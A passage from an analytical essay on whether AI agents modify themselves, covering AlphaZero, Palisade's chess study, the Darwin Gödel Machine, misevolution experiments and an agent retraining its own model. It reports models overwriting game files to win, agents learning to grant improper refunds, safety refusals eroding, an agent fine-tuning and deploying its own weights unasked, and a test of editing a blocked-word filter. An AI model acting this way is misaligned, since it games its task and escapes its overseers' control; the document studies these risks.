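Changing the length of the search would be self-modification, because that length is set in the code around the network and affects every later move. The network would treat the new grids like the castling grids, as part of a pattern associated with winning or losing. Like the gridworld program with the flask of coffee, AlphaZero would improve itself by habit, without a self-model.

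An agent forms a habit of modifying itself only where the change helps. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that also plays Atari video games. In those games, MuZero improved only slightly with more search, and hardly at all beyond about 100 simulations per move. An extra action that raised the number of simulations from 200 to 400 would therefore help very little.

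#### A command line for a board player

Suppose DeepMind had instead added an entry for every key on a keyboard connected to a command line on AlphaZero's own computer, with each keystroke taking one turn. These entries would be far more powerful than the extra move, since a few commands could lengthen the search, replace the weights or shut down the opponent.

AlphaZero would almost certainly gain nothing from being able to modify itself through keystrokes. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that its search relies on a simulator of the rules to determine which moves are available, which position follows each move, and when the game is over. The rules of chess don't cover changes to computer files, so the simulator would treat a keystroke as leaving the pieces where they are and passing the turn to the opponent. Each one would look like a wasted turn, and the network would learn to stop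 proposing keystrokes.

AlphaZero would also be unlikely to learn a useful command by luck. With 95 characters to choose from, the chance of typing a particular 20-character command at random is about 1 in 4 × 10³⁹, and AlphaZero trained on only 44 million games. Even if it typed a useful command, its next search would still predict that typing wastes a turn. AlphaZero learns its move probabilities from the search, not directly from the result of the game, so a lucky win would barely change how often it typed that command.

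MuZero is less rigid because it learns its own world model instead of using a simulator of the rules. It trains this model only to predict its moves, the value of a position and the immediate reward, so the model does not have to reproduce the board. If keystrokes affected the results often enough in MuZero's experience, the model could learn to predict that effect without representing a file or a computer. However, MuZero would first have to find useful commands by chance.

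MuZero, the program by Schrittwieser and colleagues, also shows that a restriction can be partly learned. It rules out illegal moves only in the actual position, where it can check which moves the game allows, so the moves it plays are always legal. Further down the search tree it rules out nothing and relies on the network having learned that illegal moves never occur.

#### A narrow goal with wide means

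A program with access to the command line and a good model of its computer would have a reason to change itself even if its only goal were to win the current game. Its possible plans would include lengthening its own search, slowing down the opponent's program and editing the file that stores the result. Because only the current game would count, the program would favour changes that take effect quickly.

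AlphaZero does not modify itself mainly because its list of moves prevents it from doing so, whether by planning or by trial and error. The board-only world model blocks planning, but the extra move shows that a program can learn to change itself without a wider model. The goal alone blocks hardly any self-modification. All this assumes that moves affect only the board, and anyone who uses such a restriction as a premise in a safety argument would have to check that assumption.

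Programs can play games well despite these restrictions. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) quotes the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn, who pointed out that such programs had all succeeded in settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world". The article adds that games have a simple score, whereas a self-driving car has to balance speed, the law and human life. Nobody can write a simulator for everything that might go wrong with a company's web application, or list in advance the commands needed to repair it. The coding agent has a wide range of actions and a wide world model because it could hardly do its job without them.

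### Can a narrow goal become a broad one?

Some philosophers emphasize the program's goal. In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Jebari and Lundborg (2020) argue that AlphaZero, however good it gets at chess, cannot turn itself into a general agent that can act in many different contexts.

Jebari and Lundborg start from a standard theory of action, in which an agent acts because it has beliefs about the world and desires about how the world should be. To desire something is to be inclined to do whatever one believes will bring it about. In their view, one may attribute beliefs and desires to a machine if that helps to predict its behaviour. They don't assume that AlphaZero feels anything.

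A desire is "productive" to the extent that it can direct behaviour in varied situations. Wanting to make as many paperclips as possible is very productive because, with suitable beliefs, it can lead to a desire to buy steel, persuade somebody or even play chess. Jebari and Lundborg describe AlphaZero's desire as arranging the pieces on a digital board into a winning position, which they consider unproductive. If AlphaZero had the broader desire to win chess matches, and knew enough about the world, it would try to persuade people to play against it.

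Their argument then goes as follows:

1. An agent can check its beliefs against the world, but no observation can show that it ought to want something. It can therefore acquire new desires only from desires it already has, unless something outside it intervenes.
2. A desire that an agent derives in this way is never more productive than the one it came from. From the desire for a winning position, AlphaZero can derive the desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but not the other way round.
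3. So an agent with only unproductive desires cannot acquire productive ones by itself, and remains specialised.

They argue against a scenario they attribute to Bostrom, in which a specialised system becomes a general agent as a by-product of getting better at its task. They distinguish this from a scenario in which researchers build a general agent without realising it, which they also consider unlikely but don't argue against in full.

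#### Their replies to objections

Jebari and Lundborg discuss Iron Ore AI, an imaginary machine built to turn ore into pig iron. It seems specialised only because it knows so little. As it learns more, it discovers that there is ore under people's homes and that people resist being moved. Jebari and Lundborg accept that such a machine would be dangerous, but reply that it had a productive desire from the start and that nobody is likely to build one by mistake. That may be true, but companies now build agents with broad instructions on purpose. The coding agent's "Keep this working" is much more like Iron Ore AI's goal than AlphaZero's.

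Another objection is that even a machine with a narrow goal will try to preserve itself. The physicist Max Tegmark gives the example of a program that scores points by guiding a character through a maze to save sheep, and learns to avoid the wolf that would kill the character. Jebari and Lundborg answer that the program has only learned which sequence of key presses scores well, and that it wouldn't avoid a different predator. This prediction about how well the training generalises is plausible for a program trained on one maze, but less so for one trained on thousands of mazes with different dangers. They cite no experiment to support it.

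They also reply to the objection that negative feedback might give a machine the kind of general motive that pain gives an animal. A chess program gets negative feedback only for losing at chess, and engineers would have to give it a new loss function for Tetris. Animals, by contrast, feel pain in response to a huge range of threats, and they generalise from one cause of pain to similar ones.

Robots raise a different difficulty because they act in the real world, not in a model of it. A robotic lawn mower might discover that sticks get in its way and come to want to remove the tree that drops them. According to Jebari and Lundborg, people who find this plausible overestimate what the mower wants. A robotic vacuum cleaner, for example, follows narrow instructions, such as turning at a random angle when it bumps into something, and doesn't want a clean room.

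Finally, natural selection produced animals with general desires from much simpler organisms. Jebari and Lundborg reply that selection acted on those organisms from outside, took billions of years, and would be very inefficient in software unless researchers guided it. They therefore concede that an outside process can broaden a system's desires.

#### Training as the outside process

In his reply to the paper, Ngo builds on this point by asking where a system gets its first desire if desires can only come from earlier ones. He distinguishes between desires that an agent derives by thinking about how to achieve older ones and desires that arise because something modifies the agent. For example, a network that learns the video game StarCraft starts with random weights and no goals. After training, it tries to win, but it didn't derive that goal from an earlier one.

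In such a system, the new goal comes from outside the agent if "the agent" means only the player, and from within if it also includes the training algorithm. Ngo concludes that the distinction between an agent that becomes general by itself and one that researchers make general by accident depends on an arbitrary choice about what to call the agent. He adds that Bostrom's own example was an evolutionary search, which is a training process of this kind.

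Ngo also objects to the vocabulary, though he calls this mainly a semantic dispute. If a thermostat desires to switch on the air conditioning, a rock might as well desire to behave like a rock. He would rather say that such systems have no desires than that they have unproductive ones.

Jebari and Lundborg could answer that they allowed for outside influences all along. Their claim would then be that a system that plans only within chess won't plan its way to a goal outside chess, which is true but follows almost directly from how they describe the system. They and Ngo would presumably make the same prediction about AlphaZero, since a system trained only on chess is rewarded only for playing it well. They would disagree about systems trained on more varied material. One commenter on Ngo's reply gave the example of GPT-3, an early large language model, which might learn to act like an agent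 because it was trained to predict human-written text.

Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't rule out self-modification. It is about whether a chess program could start to care about something other than chess, and an agent can rebuild itself thoroughly for the sake of its task without gaining any broader desire. Wanting to use the 4,673rd move is narrower than wanting to win, just like wanting to move a pawn to d3, so AlphaZero could easily derive it. The coding agent's aim of fixing its own prompt is likewise narrower than the aim of keeping the application working.

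### Effects that are not on the list of moves

A list of legal moves restricts only what a program does in the game. The program also uses memory and processing time on the computer that runs it, and people in a long online discussion considered whether a chess program could learn to exploit this.

The discussion began when a participant challenged Omohundro, who had used a chess-playing machine to illustrate his argument. The participant pointed out that chess and Go programs seem completely goal-directed and find plans that no person would, yet nobody has seen one shut down other programs on its computer to get more resources. The participant doubted that a theory that can't explain this was very useful, and thought that an evolutionary algorithm might learn to do this but a tree search never would.

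Another participant described how a tree search might do it after all:

1. The search grows its tree so quickly that the computer runs out of memory.
2. The operating system stops a program to free some, and it may stop a different program from the one that caused the shortage.
3. The search now has more memory, examines more positions and evaluates them more accurately.
4. The player wins more often, so training reinforces the kind of play that filled the memory.

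The program would learn to search widely at the beginning of a game and deeply later. It would never represent other programs or choose to attack them.

This scenario is hypothetical, and nobody in the discussion claimed to have seen it happen. The person who proposed it had seen operating systems stop the wrong program, but had not seen a game program learn from it. They also conceded that AlphaZero's network might not be able to detect the benefit, and thought variants in which the network directs the search itself were better candidates.

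AlphaZero's published settings make the scenario look less likely still. In training, each of the 800 simulations adds at most one position to the tree. If a position has 35 legal moves and the program stores 20 bytes for each, the whole tree takes up about half a megabyte. Because the number of simulations is fixed, the program couldn't use extra memory. In a match it examines 80,000 positions per second, so one minute of thinking could produce a tree of more than 3 gigabytes, but its weights no longer change after training. AlphaZero also learns by playing against itself, and if both sides share a computer, extra memory helps them equally.

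The participant who had raised the challenge answered that the story depends on details of memory management. A programmer wouldn't have learned of the danger from a theorem about goal-directed agents, but could prevent it with a simple limit after looking at how the program uses memory. Another view was that such behaviour might appear if the programs ran for longer. The reply was to ask by what mechanism Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would ever develop it. That is the right question, because without some form of learning that rewards the side effect, a program that runs longer will just keep playing chess.

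#### The move that crashed its opponents

The memory scenario was a variation on a real event. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of programs that evolved in unexpected ways. One comes from a 1997 graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin, whose students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board.

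Most students used conventional search. One entry was a neural network produced by an evolutionary algorithm, which kept and varied the networks that did well. The network gave its moves as coordinates, which could be extremely large. It evolved to win many games by opening with a very distant move. The other programs enlarged their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited the match.

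Lehman and colleagues selected 32 such anecdotes from 90 submissions and describe the collection as fact-checked, but they give no win rate or number of generations for this one. It is good evidence that such a thing can happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often. The network could only name a square, and it affected the other programs through that ordinary output. It had no command line and no model of its opponents' memory.

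The tic-tac-toe player also got much clearer feedback than the tree search would in the memory scenario. An opponent's crash counted as a win, so evolution could select for it directly, whereas the tree search would have to detect a slight improvement in its own play. Neither program sets out to change itself, since the tic-tac-toe player only disabled its opponents and the tree search would change only the conditions under which it runs.

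### Chess with a command line

In 2025, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI, ran a real version of the command-line experiment. *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* describes how they gave language models access to a computer and told them to win against Stockfish, a powerful chess engine. A model could enter its moves through a script, but it could also read and change the files that ran the game, which were on the same machine.

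OpenAI's o1-preview tried to bypass normal play in about 37% of its attempts, and DeepSeek's R1 in about 11%, without anyone suggesting it. o1-preview won this way in about 6% of its attempts. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried it only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work. The methods included overwriting the file that stored the position, replacing the opponent's engine, and running another copy of Stockfish to choose the model's moves. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

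The models' instruction to win was about as narrow as AlphaZero's goal. But the models could take a much wider range of actions, and they had learned enough about computers to recognise what a file containing a chess position was for. They could therefore make use of keystrokes that would only have wasted AlphaZero's turns.

The models altered the game, and none of their methods changed a model's own prompt, scaffold or weights. o1-preview's weights were on OpenAI's servers, where its commands could not reach them. Changing itself would also have been a poor way to win, because overwriting the position takes one command, while a language model would need an enormous amount of training to beat Stockfish. Running a second copy of Stockfish comes closest to self-improvement, but it only gave the model a stronger player to use for the rest of the game.

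## Agents built to rewrite themselves

The language models that tampered with chess files didn't modify themselves, but some researchers have built agents whose task is to do so. These agents are given the strategy rather than having to discover it, so they show how much self-modification can achieve from that starting point and what else changes along with the agent's performance.

### From proof to testing

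In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that solves problems while searching for proofs about its own code. It rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite would increase its expected utility. It can rewrite any part of its code, including the part that searches for proofs. The designer chooses the utility function and the axioms, which are the proofs' starting assumptions about the machine and its environment.

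If its axioms are true, the Gödel machine never makes a change that lowers its expected utility. Everitt and colleagues gave their realistic agent a similar advantage by assuming that it knows exactly which policy each change installs. But the Gödel machine remained a theoretical design, so it has no measured gains. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), implementing it was not feasible until powerful language-model agents arrived, and the Darwin Gödel Machine then replaced proof with testing.

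*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains that, without restrictive assumptions, nobody can prove that a change to an AI system will help. Even a seemingly useful change, such as giving a coding agent a new testing tool, has effects that depend on the model's training and the task, and a tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another. To prove that a line about time zones would reduce outages, the coding agent would need a formal description of its server, its users and how billions of weights respond to that line.

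Testing is much easier than proof but guarantees less, because a test covers only the tasks it contains and the qualities it scores, not every situation that a proof's axioms describe.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent. The agent consists of a language model with fixed weights and Python code that gives the model a command line and a basic file editor. Each round produces a modified copy of an agent, and the program keeps an archive of the copies that work.

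A round begins with the choice of a parent from the archive. If an agent has solved a share $\alpha$ of its test tasks and already has $n$ working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n}$$

The first factor favours high-scoring agents, and the second favours agents the search has explored little. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children gets 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.10. One that solves 30% but has no children gets about 0.12, so the program is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent.

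Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, proposes a change. It reads the parent's code, the record of a task the parent failed, the parent's attempted solution and the results of the hidden tests. The researchers ask o1 for one improvement to the agent's general coding ability, described in enough detail for a software engineer to build it. So o1 sets the sub-goal "improve the file editor", and the agent carries it out. Zhang and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to letting the agent diagnose itself, but they found o1 better at reasoning than the other models available.

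The parent then receives the proposal as an ordinary programming task, except that the code it edits is its own. Zhang and colleagues test their agents on programming because they assume that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at modifying itself.

The modified copy first attempts 10 benchmark tasks, which show whether it can still edit code at all. If it can, it attempts 50 more. In the runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of problems from real software projects, a copy attempts another 140 tasks if it solves over 40% of the first 60 and ranks among the best two so far.

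Finally, the program archives every copy that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. In the SWE-bench run, only 51.3% of the new agents kept that ability. In the earlier break-even example, a 20% risk of becoming useless was enough to rule out a change. The Darwin Gödel Machine can tolerate a far higher failure rate because it edits a copy and keeps the parent in the archive.

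### Where the gains came from

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The successful edits were ones a human engineer might have tried. They let the agent view and replace parts of a file instead of the whole file, make several attempts at a task, and have another model pick the best attempt.

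Zhang and colleagues also ran reduced versions of the system, which help separate the effects of its parts. The Polyglot scores here come from the 50 tasks used during the search, on which the first agent scored 14.0%.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
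| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On SWE-bench, the full system gained 30 points, and a version whose editing agent never improved gained 19. At most 11 points therefore came from recursion, in which better agents make better edits. This effect is substantial but far from runaway improvement. The versions ran for the same number of rounds but on different budgets. A full run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000, while the versions with a fixed editor or no archive cost about $10,000 each.

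The archive made an even bigger difference than the improving editor. Scores fell twice along the line of agents that led to the eventual winner. An agent that accepted only changes that immediately raised its score would have rejected the lower-scoring versions.

Some of the measured gain is probably luck. The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the tasks that guided the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark, a drop one would expect if the program picks the highest scorer from dozens of agents.

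The improvements carried over to other models unevenly. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the scaffold developed on SWE-bench raised the SWE-bench score from 19.0% to 59.5%. The scaffold developed on Polyglot, where the tests had used o3-mini, raised the same Claude model's Polyglot score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues take both results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but the second gain is very small.

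### When the editing procedure can change too

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* reports that its agent's score rose from 17% to 53% on a subset of SWE-bench Verified. As in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent may rewrite its code and prompts, the model's weights stay fixed, and people chose the benchmark. The main difference is that this agent builds on its best version so far. The third row of the table is modeled on this method. The agent's 53% and the Darwin Gödel Machine's 50% come from different task subsets, so the scores don't show which system is better.

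Both agents can improve the code with which they edit themselves, but the Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change the procedure that picks parents, maintains the archive and prompts o1 for proposals. Its design also relies on its task being similar to self-modification. An agent that got better at grading essays, for example, would not necessarily get better at editing its own code.

Hyperagents, a 2026 system, removes part of this restriction. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) describes it as a single program that contains both the agent that does the task and the agent that edits that agent. The program can therefore edit the procedure that will produce its next edit. People still supply the tasks and decide what counts as a good score. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* credits this approach with gains in more than one domain, which suggests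 that the method isn't limited to programming.

Other systems vary the same idea. Ren and colleagues describe Gödel Agent, which changes its own code while running, and Live-SWE-Agent, which builds itself new tools during a task. The Huxley-Gödel Machine changes how the search picks agents by rating each agent on its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants, because an agent with a mediocre score may still lead to excellent ones.

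### What happens to safety

A programming benchmark doesn't measure whether an agent still refuses to write malware. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) studies what happens to behaviour such as these refusals while agents improve themselves. It uses "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways.

In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder, a model with 480 billion weights, worked through SWE-bench three times and wrote down the strategies that had helped. In another, a program spent 20 rounds improving a workflow for programming tasks. The workflow determines how many times a model is called and what happens to its answers. Shao and colleagues then gave both systems requests for harmful code and counted an attack as successful if the system produced that code.

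| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored strategies | Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| | Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| | Successful attacks | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The agent with stored strategies received a reminder to treat its notes as references and make its own decision. In the workflow, the model that combines the answers received a reminder to pay attention to safety. Both reminders helped, but neither restored the original behaviour.

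The new workflow called the model three times and chose the best answer, which is a sensible way to write correct programs. But the selection step selected for detail, and the most detailed response to a harmful request is often the most harmful one. In a rough calculation, if the model refuses on each attempt with probability 0.363, and the workflow returns a refusal only when all three attempts are refusals, the refusal rate falls to 0.363³, or about 4.8%. The measured rate was 5.6%. Three attempts at the same request are hardly independent, so the close match may be partly a coincidence, but the workflow can explain the drop without any change in the model's willingness to help with malware.

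The result for stored strategies is harder to interpret. Refusals fell by 45 percentage points, but successful attacks rose by only 20, so in many cases the agent neither refused nor produced working harmful code. The comparison is also between an agent with notes and one without, so it doesn't separate the effect of the notes' content from the effect of having more text to read.

#### Lessons from a single customer

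An agent can also learn the wrong lesson about its job from its memory. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of conversations between customers and a service agent that stored its experiences. The agent's behaviour was stable for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and by round 60 it had begun to use refunds to get good ratings.

The researchers also wrote 40 test cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and ratings. In more than 60% of the cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the pattern that had earned high ratings at the expense of the user or the company. Without the histories, none of the models did so. The test shows that models will follow a tempting pattern, but not how often one occurs in an agent's real experience, because the researchers put the patterns in the histories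 deliberately.

Changes to the weights had a more gradual effect. Shao and colleagues tested models that invent programming problems and then train on their own solutions. Every model's safety score fell, even when the training data contained nothing openly harmful. An extra round of safety training for one of these models raised its share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

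Tools also created a security problem. In 25 pairs of tasks, the agent built a tool for a harmless job and then had the chance to reuse it where security mattered. On average across eight models, it acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. An agent that stores an insecure tool repeats the mistake every time it uses the tool.

The scoring rewarded successful tasks, and nothing in the loop checked changes for side effects, so these agents became less safe without deciding to. In principle, a developer could run the same safety tests before accepting each new version. Zhang and colleagues relied on isolated computers, time limits and a record of every edit, and found no harmful behaviour in the agents that the Darwin Gödel Machine produced.

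### Models that rewrite their own instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models an empty system prompt, the tools to write a new one, and no benchmark to improve against. Each model's weights stayed fixed, but in each round it could draft a prompt, test it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then adopt it, discard it or declare that no further change was useful.

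Stroganov tested each model with three kinds of instruction. The first was to create a better version of itself, with "better" left undefined, the second was to make itself happier, and the third set no goal. Stroganov ran each combination three times, for a total of 54 runs, and normally ended a run after 20 rewrites.

The models differed most in whether they stopped at the right point. To check whether their rewrites were improvements, Stroganov took prompts from the runs that had asked for a better version and generated new answers with the versions from before and after a change. A judge compared the answers without being told which version had produced each one. Stroganov counted a result only if the judge reached it again with the answers in the opposite order.

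| Model | Runs in which it chose to stop | Drafts it discarded | Newer prompt better / older better / no clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 71.6% | 7 / 1 / 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68.2% | 4 / 3 / 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18.1% | 4 / 4 / 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 15.8% | 3 / 8 / 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 43.8% | Not compared |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 3.6% | 0 / 0 / 20 |

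Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to 101 rewrites, and it still hadn't stopped. The model's output described each version as a major advance, but many edits only swapped adjectives, such as "Enhanced" for "Unbounded". GPT-5.1 did worse. Its prompts grew longer, and the judge picked the older answer more than twice as often as the newer one.

Even a model's first rewrite often failed to help, beating no prompt at all in only nine of 16 comparisons. Most of the Claude models' wins came from this first step. Their later changes improved results in two of six comparisons, worsened them in two and made no clear difference in two, so these models lost little by stopping early.

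The models also based their decisions on very little evidence, typically trying a scenario once and treating the answer as conclusive. Stroganov searched 631 notes and explanations from these runs and found none in which a model considered that a difference between two versions might be due to chance. In the break-even example, an agent needed about 80 tasks to detect a fairly large improvement reliably. An agent that judges itself by single conversations can keep changing itself indefinitely without improving.

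#### Did their values survive?

Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared as values in most runs of every model. They were already present in the first prompts and generally remained through later rewrites, although 22 of the 54 runs dropped at least some of the words for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty. No model wrote itself a value that favoured deception, power or harm, even when it had no assigned goal.

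The models' unchanged weights are a simpler explanation for this apparent goal preservation. The same network wrote every prompt in a run, so it could reproduce its trained values each time without trying to protect them. Stroganov's own check supports this. When he asked the models about their values outside the experiment, the prompts each model had written were closer to its own answers than to those of the other models. An agent that could change its weights would no longer have this fixed source of values.

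The study measured the content of the prompts, not how the models behaved under them. The model that wrote the prompts also judged the comparisons, so a win shows only that it preferred the newer answer, not that the answer was objectively better. The exact rates are uncertain because each combination had only three runs. Stroganov acknowledges that writing the paper with Claude's help may also have introduced bias.

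### Instructions that shape what an agent builds

Liang and colleagues tested whether a few lines about values change the work of a self-improving agent. They gave Claude Opus 5 six programming tasks, including packing circles into a square and playing the puzzle game 2048. The agent worked in sessions of up to 30 minutes. It could change its program for the task, its tools and its notes, all of which carried over to the next session. The model, the scaffold, the safety rules and the scoring stayed fixed.

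The instruction file contained one of four short statements of values. These included "openness", an instruction to prefer bold changes to small adjustments, and "conservation", an instruction to reuse proven approaches. One control group received no values, and another received irrelevant text of similar length. Each group completed ten runs of 15 sessions on every task, and the researchers scored the results on data the agent had never seen.

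Liang and colleagues compared groups using Cliff's delta, the chance that a random run from one group beats a random run from the other minus the chance of the reverse. Across all tasks, the delta for openness against conservation was 0.58, which means that a random openness run would beat a random conservation run about 79% of the time if there were no ties. In a programming-contest problem that involved drawing a polygon, every openness run beat every conservation run.

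The openness values also led agents to write longer, more complex code and try more new methods. In the two tasks that the researchers examined closely, other language models rated this code harder to maintain on average. A higher score could therefore come with more work for the next developer, just as the workflow that solved more tasks also refused fewer harmful requests.

Some differences between the groups are unrelated to values. On the 2048 task, irrelevant text lowered scores significantly compared with no text, though it had no clear effect across all six tasks. The advantage of openness over conservation disappeared when the researchers used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, on the contest problem.

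#### Letting the agent edit its values

In a further experiment on the contest problem, the agent could rewrite its value statement in each session. The average results moved closer together:

| Starting values | Values fixed | Agent may revise them |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |
| None | 550,220 | 552,375 |

Agents that started with conservation values did better when they could change them, but those that started with openness did worse. The revised statements grew to several times their original length and became very specific to the task. Liang and colleagues conclude that people should still oversee the design of such values. That is reasonable for this task, although they tested only one model on one contest problem.

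The task and its score stayed the same throughout, and the values were advice about how to do the work, so rewriting them did not mean abandoning the final goal. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, it is closer to changing a policy than a utility function, which means even an agent that protected its goal might do it. The experiment shows that an agent with a clear score and permission to revise its methods can make good ones worse.

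### What people still decide

In all these systems, people supplied the idea of self-modification and the means to do it. Researchers also chose the score, except in Stroganov's runs, where the models had to decide what counted as better. The agents wrote the edits, and some also decided what to change and when to stop. These systems are good evidence that current models can usefully change their own scaffolds, but weak evidence that a model would choose to do so without being asked.

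## Agents that change themselves without being told to

Only cases in which nobody told an agent to modify itself can show whether it would come up with the idea. An agent that was told to, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, had at most to work out how. How much the other cases show depends on the agent's instructions. If the instructions permitted self-modification, the agent already knew it was an option. If they didn't mention it, the agent had to think of it, and if they forbade it, the agent also had to break a rule.

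### A repair that reached the agent itself

Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published on 16 September 2026, describes in detail the test that most closely matches the running example. A coding agent had to repair an application that ran on the same model as the agent, an open-weights model whose weights anyone can download. The application had to turn requests, such as one to add a column showing a rating minus 1.09, into commands in the query language kelp. Irregular had invented kelp, so no model could have learned it from training text, and the application initially scored 0% on a set of test queries.

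The prompt didn't mention training, but the agent had access to the application's code, tools for evaluating it, training software, the model's weights and the means to deploy a new model. It could have tried to fix the software around the model, for instance by adding a description of kelp to the application's prompt, but it decided that the model was the problem. It fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a set of examples) and deployed the new version, which later sessions of the coding agent also ran on.

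Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning if they had training tools and access to the weights, and less likely if there was a clear way to fix the application itself. Capable models proposed it even when neither the task nor the code repository suggested changing the model. They completed the whole update less reliably, so a count of proposals would overstate how often agents change their models. Irregular's summary describes these effects without giving rates or numbers of runs, so it shows that agents sometimes do this, but not how often a company should expect it.

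The effect of a clear alternative fits the earlier break-even example, where a log-reading tool that needed few resources made a bigger change to the agent much less worthwhile. A company could therefore make self-modification less likely by documenting an easier repair, though an agent might still overlook it.

The new model also learned things nobody had asked it to. According to TechRadar, Irregular planted six made-up values in the fine-tuning material, and the deployed model could reproduce three of them without access to the original data: a fake API key (a password for software), an email address and a home address. In another test, an agent's retraining removed a refusal that the researchers had trained into the model. Such side effects reach every service and agent that uses the model, including those unrelated to kelp.

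#### Did the agent know that it was changing itself?

Irregular writes that the agent "identified the shared model as the source of the problem". The agent could have done that without realising that it ran on the same model. Irregular's definition of agentic self-modification doesn't require that knowledge.

The agent also didn't need to know that it was changing itself. Because the agent and the application shared one model, two of the four requirements for a chosen self-modification no longer applied. The agent didn't need a sub-goal about itself, since "Teach the model kelp" was about the application but achieving it changed the agent as well. It didn't need a self-model either, since it could find out that the change mattered by looking at the application's score. The other two requirements were met. The training software and the means of deployment provided the channel, and the evaluation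 favoured the change because users would get better answers.

The agent also had nothing to gain in the session in which it made the change, since only future instances would run on the new weights. An agent that cared about those instances would have had a reason to check the new model's programming ability before deploying it, because training on a narrow set of examples can damage other skills. Such a check, or a note about the consequences for later sessions, would be fairly good evidence that an agent understood what it was doing.

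Researchers could make an even better comparison by running the application on a different model from the agent's and leaving everything else the same. If agents fine-tuned that model as often as their own, the fact that they were changing themselves would evidently not affect the decision, but it would if they fine-tuned the other model less often or took fewer precautions.

Agents can change models other than themselves. The Rio Times mentions work from MIT in which GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised the small model's score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. An agent with that skill can apply it to any weights it can reach, including its own.

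### Tests in which the agent has to notice its own limits

Two years earlier, *MISR* (Fronsdal and Lindner, 2024) had tested agents on problems whose solution did depend on noticing something about themselves. It gave models a command line, an ordinary task and a configuration file containing the agent's own settings. Some of the tasks built on earlier tests by Mary Phuong and colleagues.

| Task | What limits the agent | What it can change |
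|---|---|---|
| Find an entry in a long file | It can read only 512 words | The length of its context |
| Work through a long series of problems | It can send only five messages | The maximum number of messages |
| Solve ten multiplications or ten linked puzzles in ten minutes | Each reply takes a long simulated time | A setting that speeds up its replies |
| Write something that contains a blocked word | A filter on its output | The list of blocked words |

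All four changes affect the scaffold or its settings. In the tasks with a limit on context, messages or time, the agent received a note after each message showing how much it had used or what time it was, so it could see the limit approaching. In the easiest version of the message task, the prompt also stated the limit and named the file that documented the settings, while the hardest version contained no such hint. In some versions, a badly chosen setting shut the agent down, which tested whether it would check a change before making it.

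*MISR* also covers broken tools, exploration, social strategy and hidden reasoning. Fronsdal and Lindner tested six models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and gave each ten attempts per task. They conclude that only the most capable models can reason about themselves for the sake of a task, and that none of those passed the hardest versions, even counting only the best of the ten attempts. The boundary is less sharp than this suggests, because Gemma 2, an open model with 27 billion weights, came close to the leading models on several tasks.

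To find out why models failed, Fronsdal and Lindner also ran the tasks without the hidden limit, and separately told the models directly to change the setting. The leading models nearly always completed the tasks without the limit, and made the requested change about half the time. They attribute most of the remaining failures to a lack of self-reasoning. This is only partly convincing, because a model that makes the change only half the time when told to would fail many of the full tasks even if it always noticed the limit.

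An agent could also avoid the problem without changing itself. In the version with ten multiplications, it could write a short loop that ran all of them in a single message, so that slow replies hardly mattered. An agent that didn't edit its settings may therefore have understood its situation and found a simpler solution.

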